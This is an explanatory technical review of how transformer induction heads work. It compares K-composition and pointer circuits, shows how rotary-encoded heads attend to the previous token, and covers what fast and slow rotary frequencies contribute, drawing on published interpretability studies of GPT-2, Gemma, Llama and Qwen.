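The clearest early evidence for the K-composition algorithm comes from Elhage and colleagues' analysis of a model with two attention layers and no MLPs. One first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token, and less to the current token and the one two places back. Several second-layer heads used its output in their keys. On random tokens repeated three times, these heads attended to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. When there was no earlier occurrence, they attended to a special token at the start of the text and had no effect.

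The researchers then checked the weights for two properties that the algorithm requires. The matrix products that compare the current token with the token before each candidate must give high scores when the two are the same or similar. The products that turn an attended token into a prediction must raise the scores of that token and similar ones. The researchers measured both properties by the share of eigenvalues that were positive, and every induction head scored near the maximum on both measures.

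The team picked these heads for their strong K-composition, but that didn't guarantee positive eigenvalues, so this check isn't circular. Strong composition means only that a product of matrices is large, and a large matrix could just as well match each token with unrelated ones or lower the score of matching tokens.

The team also tested whether V-composition, in which one head's output feeds into a later head's values, mattered. They froze the attention weights and removed the contribution of all paths that pass through two heads in succession. The loss changed little, which suggests that V-composition contributed little to the model's predictions. The test did not measure composition through queries or keys.

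The software error behind the team's first composition diagram concerns exactly how simple the circuit is. To measure K-composition, the researchers wanted the size of this product:

$$\big\lVert W_Q^{(2)\top} W_K^{(2)} W_O^{(1)} W_V^{(1)} \big\rVert_F.$$

Products like this one are huge tables of low rank, so the team had written a library that rearranged the factors to save computation. Moving a factor from one end of a product to the other leaves the eigenvalues that matter unchanged. It does change the Frobenius norm, but the library used the shortcut there too, and so computed quantities such as

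$$\big\lVert W_K^{(2)} W_O^{(1)} W_V^{(1)} W_Q^{(2)\top} \big\rVert_F.$$

This is large when the later head's key reads the same kind of information from the earlier head's output as its query reads directly, as happens when an induction head compares A with a copied A. The faulty measure therefore responded strongly to induction and filtered out other composition, including what two of the induction heads read from the head that attends to the last several tokens.

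The main finding survives the correction, but the minimal two-head circuit is an incomplete description of even this small model.

This model's values contained no position vectors, so the pointer algorithm was never directly available to it. The result is good evidence that training produces the K-composition algorithm, but not that it would do so if both algorithms were available.

### A model in which both algorithms were available

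Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, come closer to testing which algorithm a transformer learns when either would work. They trained a transformer that had two attention layers with one head each and added learned position vectors to the residual stream. The input was a list of item–label pairs followed by one of the items, and the model had to give that item's label. Either algorithm can solve this task with one head per layer, so neither needs fewer heads than the other.

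The model had only 32 tokens and 32 positions, which let the researchers write its attention weights as tables of how strongly each token or position attends to every other. The strongest entries formed the K-composition circuit. In the first layer, they linked each position to the one before it, and in the second, they linked each token to a copy of the same token that the first head had moved.

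To explain how it arises, Muşat and colleagues built a simplified model with random vectors for items, labels and positions. A fixed matrix $M$ connects the position vector of each item to that of its label. They proved that, starting from zero weights and training on the whole data distribution, the model can only move along 19 directions in the space of its weights, however large it is. In practice three of the 19 numbers grew large:

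- $\alpha_3$, which makes each label attend to the item before it
- $\beta_2$, which makes the final item attend to the label that has received a copy of the same item
- $\gamma_3$, which outputs the label found in this way

When the researchers allowed only these three to change, the circuit formed slightly faster than before.

The equations also allow a pointer mechanism, in which $\alpha_1$ would make the final item attend to its earlier copy and $\beta_{10}$ would use $M$ to get from the copied position to the label's position. Neither parameter grew to a comparable size.

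The order in which the parameters grow during training suggests a reason. The output weight $\gamma_3$ grows first, while attention is still uniform, because predicting the average of everything in the context is better than predicting nothing. Meanwhile, the untrained first layer gives each token an average of all the tokens visible to it. Because of the causal mask, each item makes up a larger share of the average at its own label than at any later label. This gives the second layer a weak but correct signal to match on, so $\beta_2$ can start to grow. Once it has, training strongly favors using $\alpha_3$ to sharpen the first layer.

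The pointer algorithm has no such initial advantage. At the final item, uniform attention mixes all the position vectors equally, so the copied mixture favours no label over any other. Increasing either $\beta_{10}$ or $\alpha_1$ would help only if the other were already positive. The algorithm is also hindered because the final item has no position vector in this setup, so it cannot avoid matching itself and would put half of its attention on itself.

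This argument applies only to a model trained from scratch on one task. A language model might develop heads that copy positions for some other purpose, and a pointer-based induction head could then use them. In the simplified model, the time to learn the K-composition circuit also grows with the square of the number of pairs, so its head start is smaller in long contexts.

### Position signals in GPT-2

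Absolute embeddings make pointers possible, and evidence suggests that GPT-2 small uses something like one. Wang and colleagues studied how it completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Heads at the second "John" attend to the first and add information, including some about the first one's position, to the second one's residual stream. Later heads pass this on to the last word of the prompt, where it enters the queries of the heads that copy names and steers them away from "John".

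The researchers call this information a position signal. As in the pointer algorithm, heads find an earlier copy of a token, record something about its location, and use that record in a later query. But the circuit skips the step of adding one, because it has to avoid the earlier token instead of reading the token after it.

The signal may not be a copied position vector either, since Wang and colleagues said it was not as straightforward as a projection of the first name's position embedding. They hypothesized that it was a relative pointer, the distance from the second mention back to the first, but described their evidence as quite small. A first-layer rotary head still couldn't produce a relative pointer directly, because its output doesn't record the offset it used.

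GPT-2 learned its position vectors, so the exact rotation $T$ isn't guaranteed to exist for them. However, *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix* reports that they form a spiral, which explains why individual entries look like sine waves when plotted against position. Each step along a spiral is the same turn combined with the same shift along the axis, so one set of weights could in principle map the vector for position 5 to the vector for position 6, and the vector for 300 to the vector for 301.

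Elhage and colleagues report at least one case of pointer-based induction in GPT-2. One head attended to a similar token and copied its position embedding, and a later head rotated that embedding forward by one token and attended to the resulting position. They mention this only briefly, without the weight measurements or ablations they give for K-composition. So pointer-based induction does seem to occur in a trained language model, but this is the only published support, and it doesn't show how common such heads are. *Induction heads—illustrated* says that pointer-based heads seem to form less easily than heads that use K-composition, which is an unmeasured impression but fits the training argument above.

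### Smeared keys and short convolutions

If K-composition is the usual route, then a model that gets the preceding token in its keys for free shouldn't need a previous-token head. This is what Olsson and colleagues tested when they blended neighbouring keys, a change they called smeared keys. One extra trainable number $\alpha$ per head sets the proportions:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1},$$

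where $\sigma$ squeezes $\alpha$ into the range from 0 to 1.

In the Mira text, suppose a head learns $\sigma(\alpha) = 0.1$. The key at position 6 is then 90% "Mira" and 10% "Tolland", while the value there is entirely "Tolland". A query for "Mira" at position 20 matches position 6 nine times as strongly as position 5, so the head correctly copies "Tolland". With an even blend the two positions would tie, so the head has to learn to give the preceding token most of the weight in the key.

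Smeared keys gave one-layer models the in-context learning they normally lack, and deeper models showed their sharp improvement in this ability earlier in training than usual. If induction heads were only one of several large contributors, part of that improvement should have come early and the rest at the usual time. Olsson and colleagues concluded that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for the improvement, though in large models other mechanisms could add to it or take over later.

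Smearing changes the keys but not the values, so it supplies what K-composition needs without helping the model form pointers. The experiment therefore shows that a key containing the preceding token is enough for induction. It can't show how an unmodified model with absolute embeddings performs induction, since such a model might reach the same performance with pointers.

Later architectures include the same kind of mixing as a permanent component. A short convolution replaces each token's vector with a weighted sum of its own vector and those of the few tokens before it, using the same learned weights at every position. Canon layers, which Zeyuan Allen-Zhu proposed in 2025, are short convolutions that designers can insert at several points in a transformer block. Allen-Zhu reports that with these layers, models with no positional encoding perform as well as rotary models.

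The K-composition algorithm offers one plausible explanation for why Canon layers help. Their convolution has a separate weight for each short offset, so it can tell the previous token from the one before it even if attention can't. That lets it perform the only step of the algorithm that depends on position, and the rest is token matching. But Canon layers also help with tasks other than induction, so the overall gain doesn't show that this explanation is correct.

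### Matching several previous tokens

Matching a single token is often not enough to predict the next one well. Suppose the text also contains "Mira" at position 12, followed by "Voss". The minimal circuit gives "Tolland" at position 6 and "Voss" at position 13 the same score. If the word before "Mira" is "Ms" at positions 4 and 19 but "singer" at position 11, a model that matches two tokens can identify "Tolland" as the better prediction.

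Researchers study induction using Markov chains, random sequences in which the probabilities for the next token depend on a fixed number of previous tokens. Each sequence follows its own randomly chosen rule, so the model has to infer the probabilities from the context. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, each token depended only on the one before it. Early in training, the transformers gave every token equal probability. They then based their predictions on how often each token had appeared in the sequence, and later changed abruptly to using how often each token had followed the current one. Learning the simpler method, based on overall token frequency, seems to have delayed learning the better one.

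D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, extend the circuit to $k$ previous tokens. The first layer has $k$ copying heads, one for each offset from 1 to $k$. After this layer, each token's residual stream contains its own identity and those of the $k$ tokens before it. A single head in the second layer then scores each earlier position $j$ by comparing the tokens before it with the tokens at the end of the sequence, which has length $t$:

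$$\text{score}_j = \sum_{r=1}^{k} \beta_r \,\big[\,x_{t-r+1} = x_{j-r}\,\big].$$

Here $x_j$ is the token at position $j$, the bracket equals 1 if the tokens match and 0 otherwise, and $\beta_r$ is a learned weight. In the example, position 6 scores $\beta_1 + \beta_2$ because both "Mira" and "Ms" match. Position 13 scores only $\beta_1$.

The comparison of "Ms" with "Ms" uses copied information on both sides. The copying head for offset 2 has moved the first "Ms" from position 4 to position 6, where it enters the key. The head for offset 1 has moved the other "Ms" from position 19 to position 20, where it enters the query. So this circuit uses Q-composition as well as K-composition, but it copies a token into the query, not a position. Rotary encoding rules out pointers but still allows other kinds of Q-composition.

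The models in this study used a T5-style bias, which adds no positional information to the value vectors. In the study's hand-built version, the copying heads' attention depends only on this bias, not on the tokens.

The pointer algorithm would need a third layer to match two tokens instead of one. Before a head at position 20 could choose between the "Mira" at position 5 and the one at position 12, a layer of previous-token heads would have to give both positions information about the word before them. Copying the position and moving one place forward would take two more layers. The K-composition version can match any number of tokens in two layers, but needs an extra copying head for each one.

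The size of the weights $\beta_r$ determines how strict the matching is. The softmax exponentiates the scores, so position 6 gets $e^{\beta_2}$ times as much attention as position 13. That factor is about 2.7 when $\beta_2 = 1$ and about 148 when $\beta_2 = 5$. With very large weights, the head acts as a counter: it finds every exact match for the last $k$ tokens and predicts whatever followed them. Counting works poorly when exact matches are rare, because it gives zero probability to any token that hasn't yet followed that exact context. With moderate weights, partial matches also contribute, and they matter most when there are few full matches. Older statistical language models also mixed predictions from long and short contexts, but usually in fixed proportions, while the attention head adjusts the mixture to each sequence.

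D'Angelo and colleagues tested this on sequences with five possible tokens in which each token depended on the previous two. Besides their hand-built circuit, they trained a standard two-layer transformer with MLPs and layer normalisation. In one version of the task, contexts that ended in the same token had similar continuations, so partial matches were informative. The hand-built circuit had only two trainable numbers, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, yet it predicted as well as the fully trained models. As expected, the trained models had first-layer heads that copied from one and two places back, and a second-layer head that spread its attention over full and partial matches. In the models whose weights could be read directly, $\beta_1$ was larger than $\beta_2$. This makes sense here because contexts with similar continuations share their most recent token.

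A special token at the start of the sequence gave the models another way to avoid overconfidence. The second-layer head could send a fixed amount of attention to it, which had the same effect as adding a small constant to every count. When the continuations of different contexts were unrelated, and partial matches were therefore uninformative, models with this token relied on it and came close to the best possible predictions. The induction heads of Elhage and colleagues also attended to a start token when they found no match. In the Markov models, the start token still received some attention when there were matches, but its influence decreased as matches accumulated.

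These are tiny models with a five-token vocabulary, and a language model has too many possible contexts to check its matching rule in the same way. But the result fits two observations from models of ordinary text. The corrected composition diagram includes a head that attends to the last several tokens, and Scherlis found that an idealised induction head recovered more of the original head's effect when it matched two tokens instead of one. Soft matching of partial contexts could account for some of the quarter of the effect that his version still missed.

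## How does a rotary head find the previous token?

In the K-composition algorithm, the previous-token head has to attend one token back, whatever the tokens are. In a rotary model, it isn't obvious how a first-layer head can do this, because its input contains no position vectors.

Rotation makes the attention logit depend on the offset between two tokens, but the tokens themselves also affect which offset scores highest, because they set the directions of the query and key before rotation. A head can remove this influence by giving every token nearly the same query and nearly the same key.

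### Identical queries and keys

Suppose a head produces the same query for every token, and the same key for every token. The lengths and starting angles in the formula for the rotary logit are then constants:

$$s_{mn} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_i c_i \cos\big((m-n)\,\theta_i + \varphi_i\big).$$

Here $c_i$ is the product of the two arrows' lengths in pair $i$, and $\varphi_i$ is again the starting angle from the key's arrow to the query's. The words no longer appear in the formula, so the logit depends only on the offset.

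A cosine is largest when its angle is zero. If $\varphi_i = -\theta_i$ in every pair, all the angles are zero at offset 1:

$$s_{mn} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_i c_i \cos\big((m-n-1)\,\theta_i\big).$$

Before rotation, the key arrow is ahead of the query arrow by the angle that the pair of dimensions turns per token. Rotation turns the query one step further than the previous token's key, so the two arrows line up. To attend three tokens back, the key would have to start three steps ahead.

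Wendler builds a previous-token head by hand. He assumes that one entry of the residual stream equals 1 for every token, either because the designers put it there or because earlier layers learned to produce it. The key matrix uses only this entry and maps it to $(1, 0, 1, 0, \dots)$. The query matrix produces the same vector rotated back by one position and scaled by $\alpha$, which controls how sharply the head attends.

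The head needs a large $\alpha$ because the peak is shallow. With 64 dimensions and a base of 10,000, the sum of cosines is 32 for the previous token and about 30.9 for each of its two neighbours, the current token and the one two places back. After division by $\sqrt{64}$, the logits differ by only about $0.135\,\alpha$. With $\alpha = 10$, the previous token gets about four times as much attention as each neighbour. With $\alpha = 100$, it gets more than 700,000 times as much. Wendler says that real previous-token heads usually look like his version with $\alpha = 100$.

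### Why the head needs several frequencies

The table shows what each frequency contributes by giving the sum of cosines for three sets of frequencies. Every amplitude $c_i$ is 1, the phases make the sum peak at offset 1, and the scaling is left out.

| Offset | 1 and 0.1 | 1, 0.1 and 0.3 | 1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 2 | 1.54 | 2.49 | 3.49 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 7 | 1.79 | 1.56 | 2.54 |
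| 64 | 1.99 | 2.98 | 2.67 |

With frequencies 1 and 0.1, the token at offset 7 scores 1.79, close to the maximum of 2, because the frequency-1 pair has turned almost a full circle six steps from the peak. Adding a pair with frequency 0.3 brings the score well below the maximum. At offset 7 that pair has turned more than a quarter circle from its peak, so it contributes −0.23 and the total is 1.56 out of 3.

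However, all three pairs nearly realign at offset 64. Between offsets 1 and 64, they make almost exactly ten turns, one turn and three turns, respectively, so the score is 2.98 out of 3. Adding a fourth pair with frequency 0.03, which makes less than a third of a turn over the same distance, lowers the score to 2.67 out of 4. The realignment is unusually close because the three frequencies have simple ratios, but any small set of frequencies will nearly realign at some offset.

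Fast pairs create most of the score gap between the previous token and its neighbours. In the 64-dimensional head above, the four fastest pairs account for about 90% of it. One step away from the peak, the score from the pair with frequency 1 drops by 0.46, compared with only 0.005 for the pair with frequency 0.1. Further away, slower pairs lower the score of tokens at which the fast pairs happen to realign.

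### A proof that the head can be arbitrarily sharp

Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, prove that a rotary head can put almost all of its attention on the previous token. For any maximum sequence length $N$ and any $\epsilon > 0$, some choice of queries and keys gives the previous token an attention weight above $1-\epsilon$ at every position after the first.

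Their construction gives every token the query $\psi$ and the key $R(1)\psi$, which is the query turned forward by one step. With a single coordinate pair and no scaling, the logit is $\lVert\psi\rVert^2\cos((m-n-1)\theta)$. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by the previous token's term gives its attention weight:

$$A_{m,m-1} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{n \neq m-1} \exp\!\big(\lVert\psi\rVert^2\,[\cos((m-n-1)\theta) - 1]\big)}.$$

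The weight approaches 1 if every term in the sum can shrink to zero, which requires the cosine to be below 1 at every other offset. The cosine would equal 1 only if a whole number of steps made a whole number of turns. That can't happen with a frequency of 1, because $\pi$ is irrational, and a similar argument covers the other standard frequencies. All the exponents are therefore negative, and lengthening $\psi$ makes every term as small as desired. The same argument works with more pairs.

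The proof needs only one pair, but a head that used just one would be impractical. With a frequency of 1, 44 steps fall within 0.02 radians of seven full turns, so the token 44 places before the previous one gets almost the same attention score. For that token's weight to be only 1% of the previous token's, $\lVert\psi\rVert^2$ would have to be about 29,000. With several frequencies, much shorter vectors are enough.

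A head with no positional encoding cannot find the previous token on its own. Barbero and colleagues show this with a start token followed by the same word twice. The last token gives both copies the same logit, so each receives less than half of the attention. They accept, however, that several layers together might find the previous token with the help of the causal mask.

They also checked how closely a trained model follows their construction. Gemma 7B, an open Google model, has a previous-token head in its first layer. The largest logit a query and key can produce is $\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k\rVert/\sqrt{d}$, which requires their arrows to line up in every pair after rotation. Across seven tokens of a prompt, the head's logit for the previous token was between 18% and 45% of this limit. In two heads that attend to the current token, the logit for that token was roughly 70% to 90% of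 the limit.

Barbero and colleagues call the learned solution strikingly similar to theirs. The figures support that description for the heads that attend to the current token, but only loosely for the previous-token head. They attribute the looser match to the harder task of learning a separate one-step turn for each pair. Because the vectors are long, the partial alignment was still enough to separate the previous token from the current one. For all seven tokens, the previous token's logit was at least 10 higher, which corresponds to over 20,000 times as much attention.

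### Slash-dominant heads in three language models

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, looked for heads of this kind across whole models. If a head attends to a fixed offset, its large attention weights form a diagonal line in the attention matrix, so they call it a slash-dominant head. Their measure is the average attention at offset $\Delta$, over all positions and then over all prompts $P$:

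$$\text{score}_\Delta = \mathbb{E}_P\left[\frac{1}{N-\Delta} \sum_{m=\Delta+1}^{N} A_{m,\,m-\Delta}\right].$$

They ran Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 prompts, each cut to 6,000 tokens. They ignored attention involving the first four positions, which often receive large weights whatever they contain. They counted a head as slash-dominant at an offset from 0 to 4 if its score at that offset was at least 0.1.

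This threshold is far above what uniform attention would give over 6,000 tokens, but it includes heads that put 90% of their attention elsewhere. At offset 1, the list for Gemma-7B has 39 of the model's 448 heads, and only head 0.7 (layer first, counting from zero) puts most of its attention on the previous token. It is probably the head that Barbero and colleagues measured and numbered from one.

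Cheng and colleagues tested whether the pattern depends on the text by replacing the prompts with tokens drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary. The table shows two previous-token heads from each model. Its last two columns describe how similar the queries and keys are across tokens in ordinary text.

| Model | Head | Score, ordinary text | Score, random tokens | Share of queries along one direction | Share of keys along one direction |
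|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 0.7 | 0.904 | 0.999 | 0.888 | 0.942 |
| Gemma-7B | 19.13 | 0.364 | 0.741 | 0.895 | 0.896 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.2 | 0.560 | 0.656 | 0.957 | 0.860 |
| Llama3-8B | 1.20 | 0.333 | 0.749 | 0.978 | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.15 | 0.699 | 0.840 | 0.963 | 0.712 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.6 | 0.655 | 0.572 | 0.912 | 0.999 |

Most of these scores rise on random tokens, plausibly because random text contains fewer related words than ordinary text to draw some attention away from the previous token. The test shows that trained heads produce the pattern without meaningful text. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the pattern is intrinsic to the architecture, but the heads' weights came from training, so the architecture alone may not produce it.

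To measure how similar a head's unrotated queries are, Cheng and colleagues stack them into a matrix with one row per token, then divide the square of its largest singular value by the sum of all the squared singular values. The result is 1 when all the queries lie along one direction, because the matrix then has rank one. In each model, the average over slash-dominant heads was above 0.9 for the queries, the keys or both, and it was lower for heads in general. The lengths of the queries and keys also varied little, with a standard deviation of at most 12% of the mean.

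The cosine sum requires both the query and the key to be nearly constant, and the evidence for this is uneven. In Qwen's head 21.15, 29% of the keys' squared length lies outside the main direction, so the words can still shift the amplitudes and phases of the cosines. The sum is a good first approximation of such a head's logits, but it leaves out this effect of the words.

Cheng and colleagues also left a sample of each head's pairs unrotated, so that those pairs couldn't help locate the peak. The score of Gemma's head 0.7 fell from 0.904 to 0.043 when they left some of the fast pairs unrotated, but only to 0.902 when they chose medium or slow pairs. Qwen's head 21.15 fell from 0.699 to 0.114 in the fast-pair test and stayed above 0.65 in the other two. This agrees with the cosine sum, in which fast pairs separate neighbouring tokens. The score of Gemma's head 19.13 fell from 0.364 to 0.282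 whichever group they changed, so that head doesn't depend especially on fast pairs.

### Where the shared component comes from

To attend purely by position, a head must have similar queries and similar keys across tokens, even though the tokens' embeddings are very different. Wendler suggested finding such heads by looking for query and key matrices of rank one, which can output only multiples of a single vector. Cheng and colleagues' measurements show that this search would miss the heads they found. In Gemma's head 0.7, two dimensions account for 95% of the queries' squared length, but it takes 122 dimensions to account for the same share of the query matrix. The matrix could produce varied queries, but its actual inputs produce nearly identical ones.

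In the first layers of Gemma-7B and Llama3-8B, the cause is the geometry of the token embeddings. They lie close to a cone, meaning that they all make about the same angle with some axis $v$:

$$\frac{v^\top x}{\lVert x \rVert} \approx \text{constant}.$$

Before attention, these models rescale every embedding to about the same length, so embeddings at the same angle to $v$ have about the same component along $v$. This component serves as the constant entry that Wendler assumed, though it lies along a direction in the residual stream instead of in a single coordinate. The query and key matrices pass this component on strongly and the rest of the embedding weakly. The component is very consistent across Gemma's vocabulary and moderately consistent across Llama's.

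A shared component along $v$ also gives every query the same sign. Rank one alone wouldn't guarantee this, since half the queries could be the negatives of the others. For tokens with flipped queries, the logit would be lowest at offset 1, where it should be highest.

Qwen2.5-7B gets its shared component from bias vectors. Its queries are $W_Q x + b_Q$, so every token's query includes the same vector $b_Q$, and its keys have a similar bias. In head 0.6, the parts of the query and key that come from the embedding are spread over many directions. The strongest direction accounts for an average of only 26% of that part of the query and 17% of that part of the key. With the biases included, a single direction accounts for 91% of the query and 99.9% of the key. One sentence in the paper describes the embedding term as larger than the biases. This contradicts the paper's conclusion, which these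 figures support.

Both explanations cover only the first layer. Of the 39 Gemma heads on the list for offset 1, 33 are in later layers, where the residual stream also contains the output of earlier components. Cheng and colleagues show that queries and keys are similar across tokens there too, but they don't trace the source of the similarity.

### Faint lines at long offsets

Some heads in Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B also have faint diagonal lines hundreds or thousands of tokens back. To find them, Cheng and colleagues searched offsets from 500 to 5,000 and lowered the threshold to 0.001, five times the weight that uniform attention over 5,000 tokens would give. They skipped offsets from 5 to 499, where attention to related words would be hard to distinguish from attention to a position. The faint lines also remained when the input was random tokens.

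These heads may not be specialised for long distances, because a single head often has many lines. Llama's head 0.29 passes the threshold at dozens of offsets between 563 and 3,574. Qwen's head 0.7 passes the stricter threshold of 0.1 at offsets 1 and 2, and has faint lines at offsets 912, 924, 925 and 936 to 939. A pair with frequency 1 that lines up at offset 1 would line up again near 912, 925 and 937, so the faint lines look like places where the terms of the same cosine sum nearly line up again, as at offset 64 in the example. The study doesn't establish whether any later component uses these faint lines.

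### Whether training can find this solution

Cheng and colleagues prove that gradient descent produces a previous-token head in a simplified transformer with two attention layers and one head in each. Each prompt lists inputs, each followed by its label, and ends with an input whose label the model must predict. The labels are a linear function of the inputs, and the function changes from prompt to prompt. Because the inputs come from a small fixed set, the model can find an earlier copy of the final input and read its label.

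By the end of training, the first layer attends from each label to the input just before it with a weight of at least $1-\epsilon_1$, where $\epsilon_1$ is at most of order $1/\sqrt{N}$ for prompts of length $N$. The second layer then attends from the final input to the labels whose inputs match it, so the model has learned the K-composition circuit.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions:

- Every embedding contains the same fixed vector, in coordinates separate from the content.
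- The first layer's queries and keys can read only this fixed vector.
- Only the query matrices change during training, first in one layer and then in the other.
- The frequencies that rotate the fixed vector add up to something close to a pulse, a function with one value at zero and another, nearly constant value at every other whole number up to $N$.
- The frequencies that rotate the content are close to zero.

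These assumptions prevent the first layer from attending by content, so it learns only the direction of its query relative to a fixed key. The theorem therefore shows that gradient descent can find the right phases once a head uses only the shared component, but it doesn't explain why ordinary training produces such heads.

The standard frequencies also don't satisfy the pulse condition when all pairs have equal amplitudes. With 64 dimensions, the sum is 32 at the peak, about 30.9 one token away and about 18 a hundred tokens away. But trained heads can give their pairs different amplitudes. Cheng and colleagues plotted the sums for the pairs that contribute most in the three language models and judged that these sums met the condition.

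The head learns an offset of 1 because each label directly follows its input. Cheng and colleagues note that, by the same reasoning, the head would learn an offset of $\Delta$ if labels came $\Delta$ tokens after their inputs. Rotary encoding allows many offsets, and the task determines which is useful.

### Previous-token heads with absolute embeddings

A model with absolute embeddings doesn't need a shared component, because a head can use the place–place term to match the vectors of adjacent positions. With sinusoidal vectors and suitable weights, that term is the same kind of cosine sum that Wendler's rotary head produces, so the attention patterns can be the same. But an absolute head's weights have to pick out the position vectors and keep the words from interfering through the other three terms, while a rotary head's weights have to make the queries and keys alike so that the rotation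 determines the logit.

Trained heads don't always use the direct method. Informal experiments suggest that head 4.11 in GPT-2 small barely depends on the exact position vectors added at the input. Averaging these vectors in groups of ten, so that all the tokens in a group share one vector, hardly changed the head's attention. Stopping heads in earlier layers from attending to the previous token at certain positions did disrupt it, which suggests that head 4.11 relies on information from those heads.

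The earlier heads, such as 2.2, seem to use a rougher method. Their logits increase with position near the current token. The causal mask removes the tokens after the current one, and the head gives a low logit to any token that matches the current one, including the current token itself. This leaves the previous token as the latest candidate, so it gets the highest logit. The method fails when the same word appears twice in a row, because the head also suppresses the previous token.

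Gemma-7B's head 0.7 scores 0.904 in the first layer, where it receives no input from earlier heads. The comparison with GPT-2 small doesn't isolate the effect of rotary encoding, since Gemma-7B is also much larger and newer.

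## What do the fast and slow rotary frequencies do?

A previous-token head has to respond to distance and ignore which tokens are present. The induction head that uses its output has to match tokens regardless of distance, so a match should count the same whether the two tokens are 14 places apart or 1,400. But a rotary model rotates every query and key according to its position, so distance also affects how well matching tokens score.

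### How a match changes with distance

In the text about Mira Tolland, the previous-token head has copied the first "Mira" to position 6. The induction head compares this copy with the second "Mira" at position 20, at an offset of 14. Suppose a single coordinate pair makes the comparison, and matching tokens give it identical query and key arrows of length 1 before rotation. The pair then adds $\cos(14\,\theta)$ to the logit before scaling.

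With a frequency of 1, the score of a perfect match is only 0.14. Adding two tokens between the names would change it to −0.96, so the pair would steer the head away from the right answer. Adding five instead of two would change it to 0.99. The table gives this score at several frequencies, and the offset at which it first falls to zero.

| Frequency | Offset 3 | Offset 14 | Offset 100 | Offset 1,000 | First zero |
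|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.99 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.17 | −0.84 | 0.86 | 16 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.54 | −0.84 | 157 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1,571 |
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 15,708 |

Fast pairs also give high scores to some keys that don't match the query. With a frequency of 1, a key that points directly away from the query scores 0.99 at offset 3.

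Slow pairs avoid both errors, but a head has few of them. In Gemma 7B, only nine of the 128 pairs in each head turn by less than a quarter-circle over 8,000 tokens. Medium-speed pairs can still help when the earlier copy is nearby.

### Does rotary encoding make attention decay?

Su and colleagues listed decay with distance among the advantages of rotary encoding, and it became a common explanation for the method's success. Barbero and colleagues argue that this decay is unlikely to be the main reason.

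They prove that for any nonzero query and any offset, some key gives the highest score at exactly that offset. The construction extends the one for the previous-token head. They also consider queries and keys whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution. The expected logit is then zero at every offset, because rotating such a vector doesn't change its distribution.

In simulations, the logit decayed with distance when every entry of the query and key was 1, but not when the entries were random. Repeating one random query and one random key along the whole sequence also produced no clear decay. Decay therefore requires a query and key that point the same way before rotation. If they are misaligned before rotation, the logit can grow with distance.

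These results show that rotary encoding doesn't force attention to decay with distance. They are weaker evidence about trained heads, whose queries and keys are far from random. In an induction match, the query and key are aligned, which is the case where decay does occur, so a head that has to match over long distances benefits from using its slow pairs for the match.

### Which frequencies Gemma 7B uses

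Barbero and colleagues measured the lengths of the query and key vectors in each pair of dimensions to see which pairs matter in a trained model. A pair can add at most $\lVert q^{(i)}\rVert\,\lVert k^{(i)}\rVert$ to the logit before scaling, so a pair with short vectors has little influence. They averaged the lengths over ten Shakespeare quotations and the 16 heads of each layer.

In every layer, the slow pairs had the longest arrows on average. Fast pairs made a noticeable contribution mainly in the first and last layers. Two heads in the first layer used fast pairs unusually heavily, and both were positional. One attends to the current token, and the other is the previous-token head described earlier. The distribution was much the same for Italian, Chinese, Python code and arithmetic. Value vectors, which the model doesn't rotate, showed no such pattern, so the rotation is the likely cause.

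Llama 3.1 8B also relies more on slow pairs, although its base is 500,000 instead of 10,000 and its context is 16 times as long. In both models, the longest arrows are in narrow bands of frequencies. Barbero and colleagues suspect that these bands carry information about content, because slow rotation disturbs a content match least.

Arrow length is an imperfect measure of influence. A slow pair can have very long arrows and little effect on where the head attends, because over short distances it may add nearly the same number to every logit, and the softmax ignores a constant added to all of them. The arrows for the middle frequencies were short but not zero-length, and the researchers accept that these pairs could still play a role.

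### The apostrophe head

One head in Gemma 7B shows what a slow pair can do. It attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the special token at the start of the text. In "I'm", for example, "m" attends to the apostrophe. The logit is about 7 for an apostrophe in the previous position, about 2 for the start token, and between 0 and −12 for everything else.

The head uses fast pairs to check the previous position. Barbero and colleagues traced the preference for the start token to a slow pair with a frequency of about 0.0002. In this pair, all ordinary tokens have roughly the same query, $(-4.1, 11.3)$, and roughly the same key, $(11.2, -3.5)$. The start token has the key $(-2.5, 1.3)$. Before rotation, the products are

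$$(-4.1)(11.2) + (11.3)(-3.5) \approx -85.5, \qquad (-4.1)(-2.5) + (11.3)(1.3) \approx 24.9.$$

Gemma's heads have 256 dimensions, so the model divides these products by 16, giving about −5.3 for an ordinary token and 1.6 for the start token. On its own, that difference would give the start token about 1,000 times as much attention as any ordinary token.

Over Gemma's context of about 8,000 tokens, the pair turns by roughly a quarter-circle. With the arrows above, the start token's product stays positive throughout, and the ordinary tokens' product stays negative. The start token's product would turn negative after about 11,000 tokens, and the ordinary tokens' product would turn positive about 1,000 tokens later.

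Here a slow pair is clearly used for content, but only to identify whether a token is the start token. An induction head has to distinguish thousands of tokens, and the study doesn't trace that kind of matching through an induction head. The claim that induction heads match tokens with slow pairs is therefore inferred from the geometry and the general pattern of frequency use.

### Why slow channels eventually fail

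Barbero and colleagues prove that a content channel made of one rotating pair can't work at every context length. Suppose a head needs to put nearly all of its attention on a target token, wherever that token is. The target must have the highest logit to receive more than half of the attention.

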